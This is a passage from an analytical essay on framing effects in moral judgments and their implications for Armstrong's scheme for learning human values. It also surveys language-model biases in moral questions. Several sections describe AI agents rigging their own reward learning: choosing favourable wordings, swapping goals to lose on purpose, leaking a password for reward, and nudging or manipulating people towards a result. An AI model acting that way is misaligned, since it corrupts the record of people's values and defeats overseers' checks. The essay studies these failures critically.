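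The evidence that these effects discredit the answers is stronger for some effects than for others. A price that varies with a person's social security digits almost certainly comes from bad reasoning. But Push may simply remind people of the victim's claim not to be killed. This fits the argument in Kumar and May's *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (2019) that sweeping attacks on moral beliefs face a dilemma. Either the suspicious factor is not a main basis for the beliefs, or it is one but doesn't make them unjustified. May has also argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues dispute those estimates and argue that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if the estimates were correct.

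Demaree-Cotton's point is a better defense of the person who makes a judgment than of an AI that has to use that judgment. Suppose one wording leads someone to think carefully about the five people the trolley will hit, and another leads them to think just as carefully about the one. They could reason well both times, and the AI would still have two incompatible answers.

### Clear and confident judgments

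People might be able to tell which of their judgments to trust. Two studies in *On intuitional stability* (Wright, 2010) suggest that judgments about concrete cases are often stable and that people know which ones are. If so, an AI could rely on the answers people feel sure about and treat the rest with caution.

Andow argues that this evidence shows less than it seems to. Suppose an earlier question lowers every rating by one point on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who would have answered 4.5 now answers 3.5, switching from agreement to disagreement. A more confident person who would have answered 6.5 now answers 5.5 and still agrees. Confidence would predict who changed sides, even though both ratings moved equally far. If strength means distance from the midpoint of 4, the strength of the confident person's judgment has fallen by 40%, from 2.5 to 1.5.

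The strength of moral judgments matters when they conflict. Two people may both think it wrong to claim benefits without being entitled to them, and both think the state should support disabled people. If one feels strongly about the first and the other about the second, they will design very different benefit systems. Andow calculates that the order of the cases in Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment shifted ratings of every case except Push by 0.74 to 0.95 standard deviations.

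Andow suggests that philosophers use the direction of their intuitions and ignore the strength. Armstrong's scheme can't easily do this, because it uses those strengths as weights. Asking people how sure they are may not be enough either, since question order affected philosophers who said they had a stable opinion as much as it affected others.

### Which facts count, and how much

Some intuitionists never relied on verdicts. W. D. Ross held that people can know which facts count for or against an act, such as that it would break a promise, but can't know for certain what they ought to do overall. Philip Stratton-Lake used this idea to reply to the framing experiments. People may disagree about diverting the trolley, but he found it hard to imagine anyone denying that the death of the one person counts against it.

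*Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow, 2019) reports six experiments that tested this prediction. In one, 98 people read the disease problem and said which programme they favoured. They then said whether each possible result counted for or against the programme that would cause it.

| Response | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the certain programme | 66% | 20% |
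| 200 survivors count in favour of it | 87% | 90% |
| 400 people dying, or not being saved, counts against it | 74% | 92% |
| The chance that everyone lives counts in favour of the gamble | 94% | 84% |
| The risk that everyone dies counts against the gamble | 91% | 84% |

The wording changed support for the certain programme by 46 points, but a large majority agreed with each statement about what counted. Agreement differed by a statistically significant amount only for the statement about the 400, which fits DeKay's estimate that "400 not saved" sounds milder than "400 die".

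The trolley experiments were less reassuring. In some conditions, more than a third of people disagreed that a fact such as the bystander's death counted against acting. Roughly one in five said a fact counted in one trolley case but not in another case where it was also present. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) suspected these participants had misread the question as asking whether the act was right overall. Dabbagh repeated two of the experiments with 826 people in total. Half answered the original questions. The other half first said whether the person should act, then read that each fact should be "evaluated on its own".

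| Result | Original questions | Clearer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the facts counted (two experiments) | 70% and 66% | 90% and 87% |
| Gave inconsistent answers across the two cases | 23% and 26% | 10% and 12% |
| Agreed that saving five counts in favour of diverting the trolley, when that case came first | 91% | 95% |
| Agreed with the same statement when it came after Push | 62% | 93% |

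The order effect disappeared, and people agreed with the statements about as often as they correctly solved a simple puzzle about who was shortest. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains much of the earlier disagreement. But every statement was one that intuitionists expect people to accept, and the clearer version offered only "agree" and "disagree", so someone who agreed with everything would have counted as having perfectly reliable intuitions. Dabbagh also didn't repeat the comparison between the "saved" and "die" wordings.

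These results are fairly encouraging for the part of Armstrong's scheme that collects partial preferences, because preferring one of two situations that differ in a single respect is much like judging that the difference matters. Most people agree that a death counts against an act, however the question is put. Their judgments of how much it counts are much less steady, and the scheme relies on those judgments too.

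### Stable intuitions that contradict each other

Another reading of the evidence is that people's intuitions hardly change. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) begins with priming, the supposed power of small cues, such as a dirty desk, to change how people think. Many researchers once took both priming and framing as signs that almost anything can sway people's judgments. Priming effects in social psychology then repeatedly failed to replicate, while framing effects held up. Knobe therefore looks for an explanation of framing that doesn't require people's intuitions to be unstable.

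His proposal is that people have several steady intuitions that are inconsistent with one another. When he considers the disease problem, he has three:

- With the "saved" wording, the certain programme is correct.
- With the "die" wording, the gamble is correct.
- The correct answer can't differ between the two wordings.

The three intuitions can't all be true, but Knobe reports having them all at the same time. He compares this with a visual illusion, which persists even after people learn that it is an illusion. Moral luck produces the same kind of conflict. A drunk driver who happens to hit someone seems to deserve more blame than one who doesn't, yet it also seems that luck can't affect blame.

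Knobe's account fits the wording effects well, since the disease problem still affected people who recognised it, as an illusion would. The account fits some other effects less well. Few people can have a steady intuition that an unpleasant noise is worth 60 cents after hearing one number and 40 cents after hearing another. The account also does not explain why one in seven people reversed their answer to an unchanged dilemma within about a week. Knobe's main evidence is his own experience of the problem, and other people may see only one side at a time. Researchers could test the account by giving the same people both wordings every week for several weeks. If Knobe is right, each person should keep giving the same answer to the same wording.

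The difference between conflict and wavering matters a great deal when an AI is learning someone's values. Suppose two people each answer the disease problem ten times, five times with each wording, and each choice of the certain programme scores +1 and each choice of the gamble scores −1. Ana picks the certain programme every time she reads "saved" and the gamble every time she reads "die". Ben picks at random and happens to choose each programme five times. Both average 0. That is a reasonable summary of Ben's answers, and more questions would make it more precise. But it makes Ana look indifferent when she never is, and another thousand questions split equally between the wordings would give the same result.

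Armstrong's optional rule of reducing a preference's weight when answers vary across phrasings would make this worse, because it would treat Ana's two firm reactions as weak evidence, just like Ben's guesses. An AI could tell Ana and Ben apart by repeating each wording, but it would then have to help Ana resolve the conflict. She could give up either reaction or decide that the wording matters, and her ten answers don't show which she would choose.

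### When there is no earlier preference to find

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument assumes that the questions have correct answers. That may be true of right and wrong, but it is less clearly true of what a person values, which is what Armstrong's AI is meant to learn. If people construct a preference while answering, there may be no earlier fact about whether they prefer the programme with the certain outcome. In that case, neither of the answers they give under the two wordings misreports an existing preference.

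One commenter on Armstrong's research agenda went further, arguing that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only when somebody describes them with a particular model. On this view, once designers have chosen the model and the learning method, there are no "actual preferences" left for the AI to check its results against. The commenter thought designers should aim to model people as they want to be modelled. The commenter found this liberating but worried about having to tell the public that the AI would settle for something adequate because people have no actual preferences.

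Armstrong suggested saying instead that people have no *consistent* actual preferences, so the AI would look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. This changes more than the wording, because in his scheme partial preferences exist in people's mental models, even if designers had to decide to call them preferences. An AI could therefore be wrong about whether Ana reacts against "400 people will die". But she doesn't already have a single ranking of the two programmes that takes all her reactions into account. His answer leaves open what makes one approximation better than another when both cover the same contradictions. An AI could still reject some results, such as a world without human company in which nobody suffers a painful conversation, because nearly everyone's partial preferences count against it.

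Even if there was no fact about the answer before the question was asked, some ways of forming one can be worse than others. Demaree-Cotton notes that people who deny that moral judgments can be true or false may still call a way of forming them unacceptable. A judge who decided cases by the last digit of the file number would be open to the same criticism, even where the law gave no answer.

People may also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if an AI told people what their true preferences were, they would probably insist that their real preferences were slightly different. If the AI's version was fairly safe, he suggested, people might want the AI to nudge them subtly towards accepting it. Another commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the result, and warned that they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. Nudging people also conflicts with one purpose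 of the scheme's short questions, which is to prevent manipulation. It would mean treating a person's disagreement as an obstacle, when it could be evidence that the AI has got their preferences wrong.

### False, unsettled or not the person's own

People can object to an answer in three ways that are easy to confuse. The answer may be false, because it misstates a fact about what is right or what the person values. It may be indeterminate, because nothing about the person settles the question. Or it may lack authority, meaning that nobody has a good reason to act on it in the person's name.

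| Influence on the answer | Complaint it best supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to add up combined gambles | Falsity | Everyone chose the better combination after seeing the totals |
| Mentioning only half of each outcome | Falsity | Complete descriptions removed more than half of the gap |
| "Saved" or "die" in complete descriptions | Indeterminacy | It isn't obvious which reaction a person should give up |
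| Judging Push before Switch | Indeterminacy, for Switch | Answers to Switch moved easily and answers to Push hardly did |
| Choosing or filling in a number | Indeterminacy | The formats imply different rates of exchange, with no agreed way to pick one |
| An irrelevant number | Indeterminacy and lack of authority | People seem to accept a range of prices, and the number picks one |
| Taking the wording as a recommendation | Lack of authority | The answer repeats what the speaker seems to think |
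| Reversing an answer a week later | Indeterminacy, in part | Some people wavered and others changed their minds |

Some of these classifications are uncertain. If people who judge Switch first have overlooked the victim's claim, their answer may be mistaken, and judging Push then corrects it. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives could justify the killing gives a false answer by filling in a number. Bad tastes and distance in time have little or no effect on answers, so they support none of the complaints.

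Lack of authority is the hardest complaint to define. An outside cause isn't enough to establish it, since everyone's values have outside causes. A more promising test is whether the person would stand by the answer after learning what produced it. Someone who learned that their social security number had raised their price would probably want to change it, but someone who learned that Push had reminded them of the victim might be glad of the reminder.

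An answer can pass or fail this test whether or not the person's preference was settled before the question was asked. If nothing about Ana settles which programme she prefers, choosing between them by coin toss would not misrepresent her. But if a question-writer knows how she reacts to each wording and shows her only the one that leads her to the programme the writer wants, the writer has made the choice for her.

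## When the choice of questions decides the result

A question-writer can get Ana to favour the certain programme by using "saved" more often than "die", without having to persuade her of anything.

Short questions might protect people from two kinds of influence. Questioning can change a person's values, or it can steer the result, so that the record of their values differs even though the person hasn't changed. Armstrong's reasons for keeping questions short, in *One-step hypothetical preferences*, mostly concern changes to the person, and short questions do much less to prevent steering.

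### Predicting answers instead of asking for them

Asking someone a question can change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that after making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. One-step hypotheticals concern issues that are new to the person, so weak preferences will be common, and asking the question aloud could easily strengthen them.

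In Armstrong's scheme, the AI avoids this by predicting nearly all the answers. But prediction doesn't prevent steering:

1. A question that nobody asks can't change anyone.
2. Each prediction still concerns the answer to a particular question, with its own case, wording and time of day.
3. When answers depend on the wording, accurate predictions depend on it too. An AI that knew Ana perfectly would predict both of her conflicting answers.
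4. Somebody therefore has to decide which predictions to collect and how much each one counts, and different decisions can produce different values for the same person.

Better predictions don't help, because they only reproduce the effects of wording more exactly. Armstrong's rule that every question must come first does prevent the questioner from using question order to influence the answers, as the author of an ordinary questionnaire could. But the questioner can still choose when to ask, and that choice could matter as much as it did for the price of the violin.

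The choice of cases can decide a result even when wording has no effect. Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, studies how the outcome of a vote depends on which propositions people vote on. In Dietrich's example, a three-member board has to judge whether inflation is coming:

| Question before the board | First member | Second member | Third member | Result of the vote |
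|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is inflation coming? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will the economy grow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would growth bring inflation? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the board votes on inflation directly, it votes no. If the person who sets the agenda replaces that question with the other two, the board votes yes on both, and those answers together imply inflation. This happens even though every member is consistent and nobody changes their mind.

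Something similar could happen if one person gave the three members' answers at three different times of day. Armstrong's scheme adds up weighted preferences instead of counting votes, so the example doesn't apply exactly. But someone would still have to decide whether to present an issue whole or in parts.

### A majority from the mix of wordings

In the original disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain programme under "saved" and 22% chose it under "die". Let w be the share of questions that use "saved". If the people who see each wording are alike and every answer counts equally, the percentage of answers that favour the certain programme is

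72w + 22(1 − w) = 22 + 50w

The certain programme's share of answers passes 50% when w, the "saved" questions' share of the total, is above 0.56. A narrow majority of answers favours the gamble with 55 "saved" questions in every 100, but the certain programme with 57. An even split of questions, which many people would call neutral, gives the certain programme 47%. A writer who couldn't change the questions could get the same results by changing their weights, with w as the "saved" questions' share of the total weight.

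That calculation pools everyone's answers. The change is more abrupt if the AI works out each person's values separately. Suppose that 22% of people always pick the certain programme, 28% always pick the gamble and the other 50% follow the wording. This is the least switching that fits the original results. People who follow the wording favour the certain programme in a share w of their answers, so most of their answers favour it only when w is above 0.5. The AI would therefore record 22% of people as favouring the certain programme if w were 0.49, and 72% if w were 0.51.

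Changing the mix of gain and loss wordings cannot reverse every majority. In DeKay's more recent data, 76% chose the certain option under the gain wording and 52% under the loss wording, so any mix of the two gives the certain option between 52% and 76% support. A writer who wanted the gamble to win would have to find a wording that favors it more than the loss wording does.

### A fixed and public rule

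A defender of Armstrong's scheme could reply that nobody needs to have this freedom. The designers could publish a rule for choosing cases, wordings and weights before the AI makes any predictions, and then apply it to everyone. The value of w would be public, and neither the AI nor its operators could adjust it after seeing what result was likely.

This would stop anyone from steering individual results, but someone still has to choose the rule, and rules that sound equally neutral can give opposite results. Suppose the rule is to use every common expression for the outcome and count them all equally. A first list might have five expressions for survival (saved, rescued, spared, survive, live) and three for death (die, perish, are killed). If the survival expressions all have the same effect as "saved" and the death expressions the same effect as "die", w is 0.625 and the certain programme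 gets 53% support. Adding "are lost" and "lose their lives" gives five of each and reduces support to 47%. Whoever wrote the list may not have intended either result.

Whether such a rule gives its authors control depends on whether they could predict people's answers when they chose it. If so, they could have tried many respectable rules in private and published the one whose results they liked. Critics could ask why the list had eight expressions instead of ten, but they would need similar predictions to see what difference the choice made.

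If the authors really couldn't foresee the results, the reply is right and nobody is steering. The rule would still determine what the AI records as Ana's preference, for reasons that have nothing to do with her. That is arbitrary, but it is better than steering, because an arbitrary rule is less likely to favour the same people's interests on every issue.

### The best of many wordings

Experiments on wording usually compare two versions of a question, and reviews then average the differences. Those averages are a poor guide to how much a writer could change people's answers by searching for the wording with the largest effect.

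A simple model shows how much searching for a favorable wording could add to an option's support. It assumes that support is normally distributed across possible wordings, that the available wordings are independent draws from that distribution, that the writer knows how each would perform, and that all of them would pass as fair. Any one wording has a 93.3% chance of producing support less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that ten wordings all fall below that point is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so the best of ten exceeds it about half the time. The table gives the expected value for the best wording, and the support it would produce if average support were 45% with a standard deviation of 6 points.

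| Wordings to choose from | Standard deviations above the mean | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 54% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 64% |

An experimenter who compared two randomly chosen wordings would find an average gap of 1.13 standard deviations, or about 7 points. A writer with 100 wordings to choose from could shift the result by about 30 points by using the most favourable wording instead of the least favourable.

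Averaging over many questions reduces random wording effects, but it doesn't remove the bias from a deliberate search for favourable wordings. If a writer chose wordings at random for 100 questions like this one, the effects would mostly cancel, and the average would typically be off by about 0.6 points. If the writer used the most favourable of ten wordings for each question, the effects would all go the same way, and the average would stay about 9 points too high.

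A real writer would probably gain less than in the model. Writers can't predict the effect of each wording perfectly, and if predicted and actual effects had a correlation of only 0.5, the expected gain would halve. Choosing from 100 wordings would still raise support from 45% to about 52.5%. Some of the most effective wordings would also sound slanted, and the writer would have to drop them. Researchers tend to test wordings they expect to matter, so published averages already include some selection.

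But DeKay's experiment suggests that trying only a few wordings can be enough to find a large effect. Changing which half of each outcome the question mentioned widened the gap between the gain and loss wordings from 24 points to 71. DeKay designed those versions to test psychological theories, though, so they are not a random sample of possible wordings.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

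An AI that chooses its own questions may have a reason to search for favourable wordings if it also gains from the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically for an agent that is still learning its reward function, the measure of success it should maximise, while already acting to get a high score.

The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father will say "doctor", they can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

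In the general version, h is the complete history of what the agent does and observes, and R is a possible reward function. A learning process gives the probability P(R | h) that the agent should adopt R after history h. Averaging over the possible reward functions gives

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent then follows. Otherwise it is riggable, meaning the agent can shift the expected result through its choice of actions.

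Uninfluenceable learning has to meet a stricter condition. The right reward function must depend only on the environment, meaning the facts about the world outside the agent, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about those facts. If μ is a possible environment, then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The child's learning process can fall into any of these categories, depending on what the child believes about their parents:

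| Belief about the parents | Type of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, because either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | None on average, but it decides the career if the parents disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | It decides the career |

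Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse also holds with respect to the average reward function e(h), if the set of possible environments is large enough.

They also prove that riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a sure loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because a banker's reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is better than a doctor's reward of 1. But asking her lowers the reward by both standards, from 10 to 9 for a banker and from 1 to 0 for a doctor. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept a sure loss in this way. An agent that learns by an unriggable process and maximises its expected reward never does.

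Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

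The researchers simulated the child's problem with an agent that moved around a small grid. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either, remained officially undecided and went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own count and −0.1 by the correct standard. An AI that chose which moral questions to ask could likewise avoid one whose answer it expected to dislike. Armstrong's scheme prevents this if the rule specifies which predicted answers count, because those answers count whether or not anyone asks the question.

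The paper's general solution is similar. Suppose an AI's goal is whatever the note in an envelope says in an hour. The AI could write the note itself. But if its goal is whatever the note would have said had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by replacing the note. Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if it depends in this way on what would have happened under a fixed default policy.

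Somebody has to choose that default, so the solution moves control from the AI to whoever writes the rule. In the grid experiments, the default was to go to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. If the researchers had chosen the father, his answer would have been correct, and the learning would have been just as uninfluenceable. Similarly, the AI couldn't influence a scheme that fixed the share of "saved" questions, but the certain programme would get 27% of the answers if that share were 0.1 and 67% if it were 0.9.

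Mistakes in the choice of questions are also hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle much of it in advance. If they later found that their list of expressions was lopsided, being able to change it could also give the AI a reason to influence the correction.

### Questioners with and without a stake

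Someone who writes a fixed questionnaire can steer the result when writing it, but not in response to anyone's answers. An adaptive questioner chooses each question based on earlier answers. It may do this only to learn more, or because it gains from particular answers.

Many methods for learning moral preferences are adaptive, meaning they choose each question based on earlier answers, though they aren't designed to favor any particular result. For example, a method may ask about the pair of kidney patients for which its current estimate of the person's preference is least certain. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that such methods assume stable preferences and answers that don't depend on the sequence of questions. In their simulations, adaptive questions worked well when preferences were fairly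 stable or cases had few features, but did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when preferences changed drastically and cases had many features.

An early answer can therefore have a lasting effect that nobody intended. A questioner that began with Push might get a harsh verdict on Switch, infer a strong objection to killing and choose its next cases accordingly. Explanations given with the questions can add to this effect. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot ask about the features of a task it was unsure of and tell people to attend to those features. Both changes helped the robot learn what people wanted. In a trolley case, though, drawing attention to the one victim or to the five people in danger can change the answer.

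A questioner that gains from certain answers has a reason to cause such effects deliberately. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a forum bot that earns a reward for admitting users who know a password. The bot earns more reward if it tells users the password while asking for it, much as a leading question includes the answer the questioner wants.

The disease problem offers a subtler version. Suppose an AI treats whatever a person says as their true preference, and gets a reward of 10 if it ends up carrying out the certain programme and 1 if it ends up with the gamble. If p is the probability that the person picks the certain programme, the AI expects

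10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

The AI expects 7.48 if it asks with "saved" and 2.98 if it asks with "die", so it will ask with "saved". The process is riggable because the AI's choice of wording changes what it expects to learn. It would become unriggable if the AI had to choose the wording with fixed probabilities.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language account of the research, compares unriggability to a basic rule of evidence. Someone about to look at a tossed coin can expect to become certain how it landed, but can't expect to become certain that it landed heads unless they can turn it over. An AI that knows "saved" will make the certain programme look more popular can influence what it concludes in a similar way, unless it corrects for the wording when it interprets the answer. To do that, it would need to know how Ana's two reactions should count, and her answers don't settle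 that.

### Nudging people towards the result

An AI can have a reason to change people even when it can't influence its learning process. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent whose fixed goal is to make its human teacher smile. The goal is certain from the start, so the agent can't influence what it learns, but it could inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Predicting people's answers without asking them has the same limitation, because it protects them only while the AI is working out their values.

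Armstrong suggested that an AI might subtly nudge people towards accepting its version of their values, to keep that version stable. This nudging would change respondents after the predictions were complete. He also suggested involving people in building that version, so that they would accept it more readily.

The commenter who objected to nudging thought that people who were free to change the result might learn over time that changing it on a whim didn't help them. I think it is better to leave them free, because a person's agreement is no longer a check on the AI's account of their values if the AI produced that agreement.

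*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which later approval is not enough. Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will come to believe them and want more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

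Using Bob's original values would prevent this, but if he were already a believer when the AI learned his values, the AI would keep reinforcing his beliefs. Armstrong's scheme records values over a short period, so it also risks fixing them at a bad moment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI should do when preferences can change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

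### Comparison with long reflection

Long guided reflection gives a guide control over the order of the arguments. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and hears five arguments for a view and five against. Each argument moves them a fifth of the remaining distance towards 100 or 0. They end at about 27 if they hear the arguments in favour first, and at about 73 if they hear the arguments against first. The difference would probably be smaller for people who went back over the earlier arguments, but a guide could also choose which arguments to include and adapt each one to the person's last reply.

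The guide would also change the respondent, who might sincerely endorse a conclusion they would have rejected had they heard the arguments in another order. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on manipulation, argues that nobody has found a principled line between good counsel and manipulation. One standard it considers is the conclusion a person would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. If the order of arguments affects that conclusion too, there may be more than one such standard.

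The same essay rejects the idea of an AI that has no stake in what people end up wanting, because an AI can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether people understand it. This objection is weaker for short questions, which need so little explanation that a questioner can more easily be indifferent to the answer.

Someone who spends months reflecting with a guide can ask for the opposing case, look for arguments elsewhere or refuse to continue. In Armstrong's scheme, people never hear the questions, so they are protected from being changed by them, but they also can't notice that most of the questions used the word "saved".

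## What happens when an AI writes the questions or predicts the answers

An AI that carried out Armstrong's scheme would choose all the questions, ask people a few of them, and predict how people would answer the rest. No existing system can simulate a particular person's brain, so the closest available predictor is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and some researchers have proposed using them in place of human participants. But wording also affects a model's answers, and not always in the way it affects people's.

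### Models as stand-ins for people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in three studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). People often prefer doing nothing to acting, even when acting would do more good. This is called omission bias, and the models showed it more strongly than the people did.

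404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes questions about helping others, such as one about someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant changing course. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant changing course, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before.

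Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from an internet forum and asked about each act and its opposite, such as leaving a meeting to help a roommate and staying in the meeting. The form of the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. If the two forms contribute equally to each gap, a survey that asked only "is this acceptable?" would understate people's approval by about 2 points, but could understate it by about 17 if the most biased model answered in their place.

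Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A version of Llama without that training didn't show them, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. A designer who wants to predict answers would do better to start with something like Centaur than with a commercial chatbot. These models are now old, though newer ones have similar problems.

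Models reproduce some human patterns. In *A moral Turing test*, two versions of GPT-3.5 showed the usual human tendency to accept a sacrifice more readily when it is impersonal, as in Switch, than when it is personal, as in Push. Other effects have been found only in the models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an experiment on judgments about people in different professions, in which the order of presentation had no detectable effect on about 600 people but a large effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

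### Disagreement about kidneys

Models miss much of the disagreement among people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models the kind of kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had used. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17% of human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in nearly every scenario and the models hardly ever did.

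The models mostly agreed with people when one patient had a clear advantage. On Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, they often favoured the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to how long the patient had waited. A predictor like this would be accurate on easy questions and unreliable on the ones that show how a person trades one value against another.

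Extra training made models better at predicting a typical respondent's answers, but Armstrong's scheme needs predictions of a particular person's answers. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on the same people's next ten answers. The best model improved from 58% correct to 77%, about as good as a simple decision tree. But the models were given only descriptions of the patients, not who was answering, so they could not tailor their predictions to each person. When the researchers instead gave a model a few of one person's choices, it still failed to recover that person's preferences.

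Training also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. An AI that imitated people's overall rate of indecision in this way would look realistic in a summary table but misreport what individuals were undecided about.

### Word, position and verdict

Someone with a settled view should answer yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?", or the reverse. A model that answers no to both might be biased toward the word "no", toward the position where it appears, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes by varying each independently. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families,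 some with several levels of reasoning.

Every version tested had at least one of the biases. The largest gap was in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers when it didn't reason first. Its support for the option with better overall consequences differed by 91 points depending on whether "yes" or "no" expressed that support. The word "no" accounted for 70 of those points, and its position after "yes" accounted for the other 21. Printing "no" first would reverse the second effect and reduce the gap to 49 points (70 − 21). These figures are less certain than most of the others because some of this model's answers were unusable.

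GPT-5.6-Luna did much better on this measure, with a gap of only 8 points. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a strong tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed, scoring 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this tendency. A designer who checked only whether the two forms of a question got matching answers would have chosen Luna as one of the least biased models.

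Reasoning before answering cut Sonnet 4.5's gap by 70 points but left Luna's almost unchanged, although Luna's hidden tendency to affirm fell by about half. In another model, reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word.

Huang also modelled how these biases depend on the dilemma. Let θ be the model's own leaning towards an act, from −1 to 1, which Huang estimated from numerical ratings. Let m be the strength of the wording's pull and s how gradually the model moves from no to yes as its leaning changes. The probability that the model endorses the act under each of two matched wordings is

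p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Suppose m is 0.4 and s is 0.2. If the model has no leaning (θ = 0), it endorses the act 88% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other. If it leans fully towards the act (θ = 1), the figures are 99.9% and 95%. So a model can seem unaffected by wording because the test contained only cases where it already leaned strongly one way.

The models' leanings were fairly steady despite these biases. When they answered in their own words and another model classified the answers, the classifications correlated closely with the numerical ratings (0.87 for the median configuration). This shows that a model has a consistent position of its own, which may be quite different from that of the person it is meant to predict.

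*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and concluded that some earlier claims about models' moral judgments did not hold. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models with leading questions. The models agreed more when the user sounded unsure, and every model's answers varied with the user's tone.

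### Framing without a human comparison

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a survival vote, 20 times in each of two wordings. Everyone in the world must choose A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die if too few others choose it. When the wording began with "If you choose option A, you will survive", the models chose B in 4.3% of responses. When it described what would happen to the whole group, including that everyone would survive if most people chose B, they chose B in 68.8% of responses.

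This gap of more than 64 points is larger than the 50-point gap in the original disease problem, but that doesn't show that models are more easily swayed than people. Wang and Zhang tested no people, and a reader of the second wording has to work out that choosing A is always safe. Leaving half of an outcome unstated had a similarly large effect on people in DeKay's experiment. The effect also varied widely between model families, with the DeepSeek models going from 25% to 35% and the Mistral models from 0% to 100%.

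Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, included a comparison that many such tests lack. They reworded dilemmas about morality, medicine, law and personal obligations in three ways, and checked how often an ordinary paraphrase also changed a model's decision. These are the averages for three small open models:

| What the rewording did | Decisions changed | Changed by a plain paraphrase |
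|---|---|---|
| Described the case in terms that favour certain values | 41% | 20% |
| Stressed short-term or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
| Made the consequences more vivid | 13% | 15% |

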